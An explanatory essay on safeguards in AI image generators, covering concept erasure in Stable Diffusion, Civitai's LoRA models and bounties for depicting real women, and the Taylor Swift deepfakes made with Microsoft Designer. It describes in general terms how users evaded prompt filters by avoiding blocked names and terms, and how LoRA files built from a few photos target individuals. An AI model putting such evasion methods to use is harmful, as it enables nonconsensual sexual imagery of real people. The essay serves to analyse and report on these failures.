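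About two weeks after the release, the company relaxed the filter. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), Stability AI admitted that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made it harder for the model to draw people. The classifier had evidently flagged many ordinary pictures of people as well as naked ones. For version 2.1, Stability AI trained the model for another 55,000 steps with the old cutoff and then 155,000 steps with a cutoff of 0.98, which excludes only pictures that the classifier rates as almost certainly unsafe.

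OpenAI had kept DALL-E 2's strict filters even though they removed too many pictures of women. Stability AI faced more pressure to loosen its filter, because users who disliked version 2.0 could keep using their copies of version 1.

The strict filter reduced nudity less than one might expect. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues gave several models the same 4,703 prompts from a benchmark for inappropriate images and counted the pictures in which a detector found exposed body parts. Many of the prompts do not mention nudity. Version 1.4 produced 796 such pictures and version 2.0 produced 417, or 48 percent fewer. The counts are approximate because the detector makes mistakes, especially with male genitals.

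### Erasing a concept from a finished model

Retraining a model on cleaner data also takes a lot of computing. Gandikota and colleagues put the figure for Stable Diffusion 2.0 at 150,000 hours on graphics cards. They proposed fine-tuning a finished model until it no longer produced a chosen concept, such as nudity or a particular artist's style. This took 1,000 small updates and required no pictures, only a word or short phrase for the concept.

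The method uses two copies of the model. One stays as it was, with weights $\theta^*$, and the other, with weights $\theta$, goes through the training. Both estimate the noise in a half-finished picture $z_t$ at noise level $t$, with or without the concept $c$ as a prompt. The training pushes the second copy towards this target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\right]$$

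The term in brackets is how much the word changes the original model's estimate. Stable Diffusion normally adds an enlarged version of this change so that the picture fits the prompt. The erased model learns to subtract the change instead, and $\eta$ sets how strongly.

If the original model estimates one number in the grid as 0.5 without the word "nudity" and 0.7 with it (these values are also invented), the difference is 0.2. With $\eta = 1$, the new target is $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$, so the word now pushes the picture away from nudity by as much as it used to pull it closer.

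Gandikota and colleagues also chose which weights to change based on the concept they wanted to remove. Changing only the cross-attention weights, which link the words of the prompt to parts of the picture, mostly affects prompts that name the concept. That is suitable for removing an artist's style. Nudity can appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, so to remove it they changed the other weights, which affect the picture whatever the prompt says.

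On the same 4,703 prompts, the erased model produced 134 pictures with exposed body parts, 83 percent fewer than the original and about a third as many as version 2.0. A stronger setting removed more nudity but damaged other pictures. Gandikota and colleagues measured the damage by generating pictures of ordinary objects and checking whether an image classifier could still recognise them.

| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
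|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

The last step, from 3 to 10, seems a poor tradeoff because it removes another 4 percent of the nudity but more than doubles the damage. This damage is another form of over-blocking, in which the model draws a harmless picture badly instead of refusing it.

Some concepts were also hard to remove completely. After the researchers erased "church", the classifier still recognised a church in 54 percent of the pictures, down from 74 percent. The pictures often still showed the building, but without crosses.

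Gandikota and colleagues reported no test on the faces of real people. Their closest test concerned five modern artists and artistic topics. Thirteen participants saw real works by an artist next to another image, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. Imitations by the original model scored 3.21 on average, and those by the model after erasure scored 1.12. This suggests that a developer could weaken the link between a politician's name and face in a similar way, but doing so would not help a private person whose photo somebody uploads for editing.

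The paper's boldest claim is that nobody can circumvent erasure, even with access to the weights. This is true in that there is no separate filter to switch off. But the benchmark prompts measured how often nudity appeared in fairly ordinary use, not whether a determined user could bring it back.

Research up to 2025 has not supported the claim. Prompts designed to defeat safeguards can still produce sexual images from models after erasure, and methods that suppress such images more thoroughly tend to make harmless pictures worse. A possible explanation is that erasure trains the model to steer away from a concept in the situations that come up during training, which may not remove everything the model has learned about it.

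A user who has the weights can also retrain the model. Mostaque, like OpenAI before him, observed that adding something to a finished model is much easier than removing it, which favours the user when the weights are open. Erasure and filtered data still protect against people who would not bother to retrain a model, but only in the versions that people choose to download, since nobody can recall the earlier ones.

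Fine-tuning can teach a model to depict a specific person as easily as it can teach it to depict nudity. Microsoft's page for Stable Diffusion 2.1 lists "Impersonating individuals without their consent" as a misuse, but also offers a fine-tuning tool that needs only 5 to 10 pictures of its subject. By 2025, Hawkins and colleagues had found more than 34,000 downloadable models, built on Stable Diffusion and the newer open-weight model Flux, that were intended to produce images of identifiable people.

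## Downloadable models of named people on Civitai and Hugging Face

Those 34,000 models all came from Civitai, a website that opened in November 2022 for sharing fine-tuned image generators. Its users offered models for art styles, cartoon characters and real people. By November 2024 the site had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). In May 2025, as it was losing the ability to take card payments, Civitai banned every model of a real person, and the models then began to appear elsewhere.

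### A small file for one face

Fine-tuning can produce a good likeness even of someone who never appeared in the original training data. The model has already learned from an enormous number of pictures how heads turn, how light falls on skin and how a smile moves a cheek, so a small set of photos can be enough to teach it what distinguishes one person's face. Many people who aren't public figures have that many photos on a public social media page.

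Fine-tuning in its plain form adjusts every number in the model and leaves the user with a second full copy. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original and trains a small correction to it. Most of a generator's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. For one such matrix $W$, LoRA uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is a tall, thin matrix, $A$ is a short, wide one, and their product $BA$ has the same size as $W$. Training changes only the numbers in $B$ and $A$.

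Suppose $W$ has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, or 1,048,576 numbers. If $B$ has 1,024 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows and 1,024 columns, each holds 8,192 numbers. Together they hold 16,384, one sixty-fourth as many as $W$. The dimension they share, here 8, is the rank.

This saving limits which matrices the correction can be. At rank 1, a column $B$ with the numbers 1, 2, 0 and a row $A$ with the numbers 2, 1, 3 give a correction whose rows are (2, 1, 3), (4, 2, 6) and (0, 0, 0), all multiples of $A$. At rank 8, each row of the correction can be a mixture of eight different rows. That is evidently enough to teach a model one face, though it would be far too little to teach it to draw from scratch.

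The result is a small file that anyone with the same base model can add to it. People who download the file don't need the photos or the skill to train on them, and they can make any number of pictures at home, where Stable Diffusion's safety filter is optional. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that people often combined models of celebrities with models made for pornography. Neither file is itself a sexual picture of anybody, which mattered under Civitai's rules.

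### What Hawkins and colleagues counted

Hawkins and colleagues started with the records of every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Four fifths were LoRAs. The models came from 2,804 users, one of whom had uploaded 975, while about half had uploaded only one.

Of the hundred most downloaded models, 97 depicted a woman, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Forty-six of the hundred subjects worked in film or television, 25 in music and 14 in pornography. Further down the list, uploaders used the word "celebrity" loosely. More than a thousand models also carried an Instagram tag, and at least one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

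Hawkins and colleagues read the names and descriptions of 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out those that hardly anyone had downloaded. Just over 2,000 of these models were meant to depict an identifiable person, and 96 percent of those people were women. Only 197 of the models were on Hugging Face.

Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped that month and reached almost 2,400 a month by December. Civitai was growing anyway, so the timing alone doesn't prove that Flux was the cause, but the hand-labelled sample makes the link more convincing. In the Civitai sample, models of real people made up 11 percent of the Stable Diffusion versions and 35 percent of the Flux versions. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the difference to Flux's better pictures and the lower cost of customising it.

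Nobody knows how many of the 14.9 million downloads were used to make sexual pictures. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and relied on what uploaders wrote. About 14.5 percent of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", but only 77 were tagged "nude" and 46 "nsfw". Uploaders had reason to avoid the last two tags because Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people.

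The count also leaves out models that their makers kept private or shared with only a few friends, which probably include most models of classmates and former girlfriends. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 24,105 sexual fakes that users of the message board 4chan had posted over 41 days in early 2026, and estimated that 56 percent showed people who were not celebrities. Yet the fine-tuned models that these users shared with each other were overwhelmingly of famous women.

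This mismatch probably has two causes. Strangers have little use for a model of somebody's neighbour, so people have little reason to share one. And someone with a single photo can edit it directly, without training a model. LoRA made it possible to target almost anyone, but it probably accounts for only part of the spread of deepfakes to private people.

### A rule about pictures, not models

Civitai's policy on real people at the time prohibited "portraying people in any mature or suggestive context". It also let people ask for the removal of their likeness, but it didn't prohibit publishing a model of someone without their consent. An uploader could publish a model of an actress and advertise it with pictures of her fully clothed, and people who downloaded it could then use it to make sexual images. Some uploaders did little to hide this use. One explained that a model of a pornographic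 actress was trained on sexual pictures and therefore tended to produce them.

Civitai could enforce a rule when it wanted to, and it tried to keep out models made for sexual images of minors, but it made no comparable effort for adults. Hawkins and colleagues found no model in their study designed for photorealistic pictures of minors, and Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. In a broader search, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, classed 1,105 models on eight sites as offering minors in sexual contexts, though this category does not separate drawings from realistic pictures.

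Hugging Face's position was less clear. Hawkins and colleagues quote a content policy against anything published "without the explicit consent of the people represented", which would cover all 197 models they found there. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, from July 2025, quotes a narrower ban on sexual content and concludes that nothing in the policy explicitly forbids models of real people. The wording may have changed in between. Either way, Hugging Face seems to have acted mainly when somebody complained.

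### Models to order

Civitai users could also commission new models through requests the site called bounties. They described what they wanted, attached example images and offered a reward in Buzz, the site's currency, at 1,000 Buzz to the dollar. Soon after Civitai introduced bounties, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many were for models of celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women. At least one was for a model of a private person with no significant public presence online.

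Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties posted on Civitai between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. More than 60 percent asked for a LoRA, and 84 percent had ended with a reward. They counted a bounty as explicit if its text asked for sexual material or if any of its example images had one of Civitai's three strongest content ratings, which cover graphic violence as well as nudity and sex. Nearly half of the bounties were explicit by this definition, and the weekly share passed 50 percent in September 2024.

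The language model GPT-4.1 sorted the bounties to find requests for real people, and one researcher then checked every candidate by hand. This confirmed 323 requests, just under 7 percent of the total. Women were the target in 289 cases and men in 31. Actors were by far the largest group, followed by influencers, pornographic performers, artists and models.

Only 24 of the 323 were explicit, though that number is probably too low. GPT-4.1 rejects very explicit images, so for bounties with such images Ghosh and colleagues gave it only the title and description, and it would have missed anyone recognisable only from the pictures. The number is also a poor guide to how people used the models, because an ordinary model of an actress could also produce sexual pictures of her, and someone who wanted them had no need to say so.

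Explicit bounties paid $6.00 on average and the others $5.30, although some requesters paid extra outside the system. If models of real people cost about the same as other bounties, a user could commission a reusable tool for depicting a particular woman for about $5 or $6.

Civitai's main safeguard was a notice on the bounty's page. It limited the request to non-sexual images and non-commercial use, out of respect for the person, and offered that person or a lawyer a way to have the bounty removed. Ghosh and colleagues found the notice on 85.6 percent of the non-explicit requests for real people but on only 58.3 percent of the explicit ones, where it was most needed. Ten of the 24 explicit requests had no notice. The sample is too small for an exact rate, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if every bounty had carried the notice, it would have helped only people who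 learned of the request.

Consent was equally hard to establish from what requesters said. In four bounties, they claimed that the person to be depicted was themselves or their spouse. One requester said that the example images showed their wife, but only after other users had questioned the ethics of the request. Nobody could check this claim, and the wife, if she existed, had no way to confirm or deny it.

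In August 2024, Civitai banned all bounties for real people. New ones kept appearing, and Ghosh and colleagues could still find some on the site when they wrote their paper. Civitai did not enforce the ban consistently, even though the rule was clear and the number of requests to check was limited.

### The card processor leaves

Bad publicity had already led to some changes. On the day 404 Media published an early investigation, Civitai stopped its website's generator from accepting prompts that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms. The restriction did not affect models that people downloaded and used at home.

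Effective pressure on Civitai came from payment processors, which handle card payments for online businesses. In April 2025, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, they got Civitai to ban several kinds of fetish content and depictions of incest and self-harm. Civitai also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped the people who made it from earning money from it.

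Civitai lost its card processing account despite these concessions. Its *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) warned users on 20 May that they had three days left to buy Buzz or memberships by card. An update two days later said the processor had "pulled out a day early, without warning". Civitai promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week, and cards again the following month.

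On 22 May, the day card payments stopped working on the site, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of all models and images of real people. The ban covered celebrities, influencers and private individuals, even when the picture was harmless. It included fan art of Indiana Jones, because the character has Harrison Ford's face. Uploaders could still access their own files for "a short period of time".

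Civitai said that potential new payment partners required the change and that it had to be finished that week. It also cited new laws, in particular the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, an American law against publishing intimate images without consent, which President Trump had signed a few days earlier. The partners' requirement explains more, because the deadline also came from them and a law about intimate images gave Civitai no reason to delete models of Indiana Jones. But the two reasons are not entirely separate, since a new law can also make payment companies more nervous.

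Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, University of Zurich researchers who had collected data from the site, found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the change, 404 Media reported. It was less clear how the site would keep out new ones. Software can compare an upload with a list of famous faces and names, but 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* pointed out that automated systems would not recognise someone who is not well known. The ban was therefore hardest to enforce for people who were not famous, who also had the fewest means of defending themselves. Civitai said it was working with partners on ways to verify consent, which might allow some of the models to return.

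### Where the models went

Users had begun saving the models before the ban. Wang and colleagues found that users suddenly moved large numbers of harmful models from Civitai to an archive site on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. The archive publishes no content policy. In May, other users organised a similar effort on Discord and copied models to Hugging Face in bulk.

By July, 404 Media had used Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models to trace more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The copies had bland names that did not indicate whom they depicted, so searching the site for an actress would not have found them. The archivists ran a separate website that matched each copy with its original description. Hugging Face did not reply to the reporter's questions about whether and how it planned to moderate the models.

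Five thousand models is at most a tenth of what Civitai deleted. That count is a minimum, because 404 Media could include only the copies it traced, and the archivists were still at work. They had probably saved the most popular models first, so the surviving models may have accounted for a larger share of actual use. However, a member of the archiving project said there were "many thousands such models which cannot be backed up".

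Some users moved to Tensor.Art, a rival site that offered a library of models and a web page for generating pictures, and had attracted users with cash prizes. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025), Tensor.Art announced in July that it was "temporarily" restricting pornographic content and depictions of celebrities, again because of pressure from payment processors.

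A year after the ban, Wang and colleagues finished counting models that their makers openly advertised for purposes the hosting sites prohibited. They found 23,947 on eight sites, including Civitai, Hugging Face and the archive. About 12 percent had been banned from their original site but were still available through the archive. Only 935 of the 23,947 were models of real people.

The difference between that 935 and the 34,439 of late 2024 does not show that the supply collapsed, because the two studies counted different things. Wang and colleagues searched for terms that advertise a harmful purpose, which would miss copies with bland names, while Hawkins and colleagues collected everything with a "Celebrity" tag. The lower count shows at most that, by 2026, few people were openly advertising such models on the large sites.

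### Demand on 4chan

In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied the people who wanted these pictures. They analysed the text, but not the images, of 282,154 posts written between 9 June and 21 November 2025 in a long-running 4chan discussion devoted to sexual fakes. Two researchers labelled 400 posts by hand according to what the writer was doing, such as asking for a picture or teaching others, and software then labelled the rest.

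Mentions of LoRAs, other models, guides and file-sharing services rose briefly in July and August, about two months after Civitai's ban. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that sharing may have shifted to 4chan. This is weak evidence because their data begin after the ban, so the rise can't be compared with earlier levels. The users' posts are better evidence. In July, one user complained that since the ban people had to make new celebrity models privately, and that models of two particular women could not be found anywhere. Guides that users shared linked to 156 LoRAs of 141 famous women and none of men.

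The ban hadn't ended demand. Medeiros and colleagues counted 17,702 requests for pictures, of which only 62, or 0.4 percent, got a reply with the requested picture. That figure is an underestimate because the software missed some replies. Users shared generated material in more than 111,000 posts, but producers mostly made what they liked and ignored requests.

Frustrated users could learn to make the pictures themselves. Of the 172 users who posted fakes under a name, 71 had started out doing something else on the forum, and 40 of those had first been in contact with someone who taught others. The teaching may have turned them into producers, or they may have sought out teachers because they already meant to make fakes. More than 95 percent of the posts were anonymous, so it is also unclear how typical these 71 users were.

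### Did the payment pressure work?

When the ban began, 404 Media expected it to hamper the makers of such pornography significantly, "at least temporarily". That seems right for casual users. Before May 2025, they could search a popular website for a woman's name, look at sample pictures and download the model. Afterwards they had to find an archive, follow a guide or train a model themselves. The extra work presumably deters some people, and Tensor.Art's restrictions closed one of the easier alternatives. Medeiros and colleagues, who are pessimistic about most measures, cite Civitai's policy as proof that hosting companies can act effectively.

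The ban had much less effect on committed users, who still had their old files, the archive and contact with each other. Medeiros and colleagues cite earlier research that found closing one deepfake site mainly moved its material to others. Cui and colleagues collected fakes dating from more than eight months after the ban, and models from the Stable Diffusion family had made about 42 percent of the images. No one measured how many fakes people were making before and after May 2025, so it is unknown whether the total fell.

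Payment pressure also works only on businesses that need to accept cards. Civitai's processor had leverage because the site sold memberships and Buzz, but processors have none over an anonymous forum where people swap files for free. Each site that gives in therefore leaves a larger share of the trade to places that processors can't pressure.

Others object to using pressure from payment companies. In *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games*, 404 Media described how these companies have long discriminated against sexual content and sex work, and had recently forced changes at Itch.io, a shop for independent games. The article cited the models on Civitai as a case where the content had done actual harm, but the companies used the same power against games that depicted no real person.

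In a survey by the Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, nearly a quarter of adult workers and businesses said that the payment company Stripe had banned them. The coalition's spokesman, Stabile, told 404 Media that it was "a slap in the face" to ban sex workers while profiting from AI platforms "that exploit their images".

This criticism is hard to answer. Payment companies are not accountable to the public, and they act to limit their own risks, which only sometimes serves the interests of the women depicted. Civitai's processors handled its payments for years while users traded models of actresses, and when they finally acted, the result was a ban on every picture of a real person. The processors' defenders can reply that nothing else had worked. Civitai's own rules had a large gap, the notices were patchy, and its 2024 ban on bounties for real people was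 poorly enforced.

Hawkins and colleagues proposed a narrower rule, under which a site would host a model of a person only with evidence of that person's consent. A performer could then sell a model of herself, which Civitai's ban prevents. But two of the models that users rescued from Civitai depict Vladimir Putin, and a satirist would be unlikely to get his consent.

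## Microsoft Designer and the sexual images of Taylor Swift

Some people who wanted sexual pictures of famous women competed to get around the filters of hosted image generators instead of downloading a model from Civitai. In January 2024, the competition led to many sexual pictures of the American singer Taylor Swift spreading on X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Their makers most likely used Microsoft Designer, a free website for making graphics, though Microsoft said it could not confirm this.

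Designer and Bing Image Creator, both free Microsoft tools, made their pictures with OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (October 2023) described 4chan users who were making racist propaganda with Bing Image Creator and sharing a guide to what worked. The people who later made sexual pictures shared their methods in the same way.

### From 4chan to X

Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, published its findings on the origin of the pictures in early February. The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024) reports that Graphika traced them to a 4chan community whose members tried to make lewd and sometimes violent images of famous women. A thread there encouraged people to evade the safeguards of DALL-E, Designer and Bing Image Creator and to share what they learned. Users who succeeded got compliments and requests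 for their prompts. The Star's *Taylor Swift deepfakes originated from AI challenge, report says* adds that these contests took place daily and had been going on for weeks.

Graphika dated the first sexual AI picture of Swift in that thread to 6 January. It found that the pictures reached Telegram, a messaging app, on 17 January and X on 18 January. They may also have passed through other sites. The Daily Mail reported that a website for sexualised pictures of celebrities had posted the images on 15 January, and NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* mentions that the viral images carried the watermark of an old site for fake celebrity nudes.

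The pictures therefore seem to have been on X for almost a week before they went viral on Wednesday 24 January. The best-known post, by a verified user, stayed up for about 17 hours and drew more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts, according to figures from The Verge cited in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*. NBC reported 27 million views in 19 hours. The outlets may have looked at different posts or at different times, and both figures count views, not people. X also listed "Taylor Swift AI" as a trending topic in some regions, which led more users to the images.

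NewsNation's *Deepfake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread on social media* reported that Reality Defender, a company that detects deepfakes, had found at least a couple of dozen different images. The most widely shared had a football theme, presumably because Swift's boyfriend, Travis Kelce, played for the Kansas City Chiefs. Some showed violence against her.

### Which tool made them

Reporters at 404 Media saw the images in a Telegram group devoted to abusive pictures of women a day before they spread widely on X. They found that members of the group used at least one free Microsoft image generator, which *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* identifies as Designer.

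In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *X has paused some Taylor Swift searches as deepfake explicit images* (2024), Ben Decker, founder of the threat intelligence group Memetica, also traced one of the viral pictures to 6 January and described users of anonymous message boards discussing how to get round moderation, especially Designer's. Two tracings to the same date make the 4chan origin fairly secure. SiliconANGLE (2024) had doubted it on 29 January because it could find nobody on 4chan claiming responsibility, and because other outlets had only repeated the claim about the Telegram group. Graphika's report addressed part of this doubt a week later, but it did not publicly name the people who made the pictures.

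The evidence linking the pictures to Designer is weaker because it comes from what people in these groups said and used, not from the generator's records. The 4chan thread named three tools. Reality Defender was 90 percent confident that the pictures came from diffusion models, but it did not try to identify which one. Platformer stated as fact that Designer had created them, which goes further than the reporting it quotes.

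Microsoft hosted Designer, so it was in the best position to determine whether the images came from it. On 26 January the company said it was investigating. Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes* reports that Microsoft then said it had been unable to reproduce such images, that its filters for explicit content had been running, and that it had "found no evidence that they were bypassed so far". DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes* reports that the investigation could not confirm that the images on X came from Designer. Microsoft was still investigating in early February.

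CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* reported that OpenAI denied anyone had made the pictures with ChatGPT or through its API. The denial did not cover Microsoft's products, which ran the same model behind Microsoft's own filters, so OpenAI and 404 Media could both be right.

### Why a filtered generator could still draw them

Microsoft's rules prohibited such images, and Designer had technical safeguards against requests for them. 404 Media found that people had evaded the safeguards by avoiding the names and sexual terms that triggered them. The image model responds to the whole prompt, including hints and approximations, so a prompt can contain nothing on a blocklist and still produce a prohibited image.

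A check on the finished picture doesn't depend on how the prompt was worded, but it has to establish both who is shown and whether the picture is sexual. A nudity detector does only the second, so it may pass a degrading picture of a half-dressed woman that would be tolerable if she were invented but is abusive if she is recognisably Taylor Swift. One remedy would be to detect well-known faces and limit sexual content more strictly in any picture that contains one. Stable Diffusion's filter already did something similar for pictures that seemed to show a child.

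Microsoft's statements at the time did not explain how Designer checked finished pictures, so this account of the failure is partly an inference. A 4chan user's complaint in Graphika's findings supports it. The user said a prompt had produced a celebrity in a swimsuit instead of naked. Something had apparently blocked the nudity, perhaps the filtering of DALL-E 3's training data, but nothing had blocked the celebrity's likeness.

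The same weakness may explain why Microsoft found no sign of a bypass. A filter that wrongly rates a request as harmless lets it through without being bypassed. Microsoft's statement could therefore be accurate even if its filters failed to block the requests.

*Addressing AI and Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse Risks*, a later Microsoft document, says that the company blocks forbidden prompts, automatically alters others, and uses classifiers to inspect the output in case someone gets past the first check. The document concerns child sexual abuse material and is not evidence of what Designer did in January 2024, but it shows that Microsoft expects some people to defeat any filter that checks only the prompt.

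Microsoft's fix in January nevertheless consisted mainly of stronger prompt filtering. On Monday 29 January, five days after the pictures went viral, 404 Media confirmed that the methods people had been using no longer worked. This is some evidence that the methods had worked before, whether or not Microsoft could reproduce the results.

VentureBeat's *Microsoft adds new restrictions to Designer AI* raised the possibility that motivated users would find new ways round the filter. It also reported that Neil Turkewitz, a former executive of the Recording Industry Association of America, objected that the changes protected celebrities but might still allow deepfakes of less famous people.

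### Shane Jones's warnings

Nearly eight weeks before the pictures went viral, Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, had told the company that people could get round DALL-E 3's safeguards. He had also noticed that Microsoft's image generator often produced violent and sexualised pictures from innocent prompts, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI. Filtering prompts does not prevent such pictures, because the prompts themselves are harmless.

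According to Jones's account, published by GeekWire, he reported the problem on 1 December 2023 to his managers and, on their instructions, to Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. The team that handled the report replied the same day that it monitored threats to Microsoft's corporate network and user accounts, that the problem did not seem to affect either, and that he should write to OpenAI. It then closed the case.

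Jones wrote to OpenAI on 9 December and got no answer. Five days later, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3. His manager told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded that he delete the letter immediately and would explain why. He deleted it but says he never received the explanation.

On 30 January, while the Swift pictures were in the news, Jones wrote to Washington state's attorney general and three members of Congress. He called the pictures an example of the abuse he had been concerned about and added that Microsoft "was aware of these vulnerabilities". Microsoft replied that it had investigated his report and that his techniques did not bypass the filters in any of its image generators. It also said it had recommended its internal reporting channels to him. OpenAI said it had investigated immediately and that the technique did not bypass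 its safety systems either.

Jones has the stronger argument about procedure. He could quote the message that closed his case, and Microsoft later added to its statement that it had encouraged him to report to OpenAI. The technical dispute is harder to judge because the public statements, sensibly, did not describe his technique. Nobody showed that it was the method used on 4chan. The episode does establish that a warning about harm to people outside Microsoft went to a team whose job was to protect the company's own network.

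On 6 March, Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and said he had also met Senate staff, Fortune (2024) reported. By then he had collected more than 200 "concerning images" from the tool, now called Copilot Designer. WHDH's *A Microsoft employee warns that the company's AI tool can generate offensive* reported that he had urged Microsoft to withdraw it until it had better safeguards, or at least to market it only to adults. Neowin reported that Microsoft blocked some more prompts a few days after he spoke out again, which was another fix to the text filter and much less than he had asked for.

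### X blocks a name

Swift's fans filled X with ordinary photos and videos of her under the hashtag #ProtectTaylorSwift and reported accounts that shared the sexual images. Some said their mass reporting got the images removed. That is plausible, but X did not say why it removed them. Copies kept appearing after X suspended the account that made the best-known post.

In its first public statement, early on Friday 26 January, X said it was removing all the images it had identified and acting against the accounts responsible. After buying the company in 2022, Elon Musk had dismissed most of the team that enforced its rules, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Taylor Swift deepfakes could be the tip of an AI-generated iceberg* (2024) suggests this may partly explain why X could not contain the spread. X told Bloomberg it planned to hire a hundred full-time moderators, though mainly to deal with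 child sexual abuse material.

X then blocked searches for Swift's name. BBC's *X blocks searches for Taylor Swift after explicit AI images* reported that users saw an error message and that it was unclear when the block had begun. Joe Benarroch, X's head of business operations, called it a temporary action taken out of caution. Searches for her name worked again by Tuesday 30 January, according to Newsday (2024). X apparently still blocked "Taylor Swift AI".

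A search block makes posts harder to find but doesn't remove them, so they can still reach people through reposts and links. It also hides everything else about the person, which in this case included concert news, journalism about the abuse and the fans' counter-campaign. The block on Swift's name was easy to evade, because anyone who put it in quotation marks still got results. Decker saw the block as a measure platforms take when they can't be sure they have found every copy.

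Popular Science's *AI-generated Taylor Swift porn deepfakes ran rampant on X* states that the spread of the images slowed only after the block. The block may well have helped, because many people who search out of curiosity will give up when they see an error message. But X was also deleting posts and suspending accounts at the time, and interest in any scandal fades, so the timing does not show how much the block contributed.

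Matching uploads against hashes of known images would have been more precise, because it would not have hidden any legitimate posts. If Reality Defender's count was roughly right, a few dozen hashes would have covered most of the images circulating at first, though not the new fakes that users soon added. X did not say in its public statements whether it used this method.

Few people have a devoted fan base to help them, as the Times pointed out, and blocking searches for a private person's name would do little to stop her classmates from sending each other a fake picture of her.

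In August 2024, Donald Trump shared false pictures of Swift and her fans endorsing him, which DFRLab's *Fake it off* (2024) examined. A year later, The Verge reported that Grok, the image generator from Musk's AI company, had produced sexual pictures of her.

### The other women on 4chan

Cristina López G., an analyst at Graphika, said that in the 4chan community behind the images, Swift "isn't even the most frequently targeted public figure". Many actresses, singers and politicians appeared there more often. 404 Media's *The Taylor Swift Deepfakes Disaster Threatens to Change the Internet* calls Swift one of the most deepfaked women in the world. The two claims are compatible because Graphika was describing a single community.

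The contests continued despite the publicity. Users were still asking for pictures of Swift on 30 January, and at least one wanted violent ones. 4chan's general rules did not specifically forbid sexual AI images of real adults. The Telegram group also kept making pictures of real people with other tools.

López G. said that participants enjoyed beating the safeguards and saw each new restriction as "just another obstacle". On this view, a repair like Microsoft's may start a search for another workaround, which is a reason to expect any single fix to fail eventually. Repairing the filter was still worthwhile, because finding a new workaround takes time and casual users may never learn the latest one.

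Two years later, users of the same boards had changed their methods. *Abusing Athletes* (López G., 2026), a report on the 2026 Winter Olympics, describes how 4chan users used LoRAs and models running on their own computers to make sexual fakes of five female athletes. Some also shared a LoRA of a television news anchor from Missouri. López G. attributes the change partly to wider access to AI tools and partly to stricter moderation in mainstream models.

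This is decent evidence that hosted generators became harder to abuse. In January 2024, people had good reason to get around the filters on a free Microsoft website, because it made good images and required no equipment. By 2026, these users were going to the trouble of running their own models. However, the report gives examples but no totals, so we can't tell from it whether the stricter filters reduced the number of fakes or only led people to make them elsewhere.

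### Bills that followed

Swift reportedly considered legal action, but it was unclear whom she would sue. Joe Morelle, a Democratic congressman from New York, used the affair to promote the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act, which he had first introduced in December 2022 and which had made little progress. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, endorsed the bill. Yvette Clarke, another New York Democrat, cited the pictures as a reason for better legal protection and had her own bill.

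On 30 January, six days after the pictures went viral, four senators from both parties introduced the DEFIANCE Act. Durbin and Graham's summary of the bill, *The DEFIANCE Act of 2024* (2024), gave the Swift images as an example of the problem. The affair probably influenced the bill's timing and publicity more than the idea behind it. The Sexual Violence Prevention Association (SVPA) thanked the senators for working with it on the draft in *The DEFIANCE Act, a bill to address and prevent nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024), and Robertson (2024) notes that the bill extended a provision passed in 2022.

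The Senate passed a later version of the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January 2026, but the House had not voted on it by late November, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) describes the bill as stalled. A separate federal bill, the Take It Down Act, became law in May 2025.

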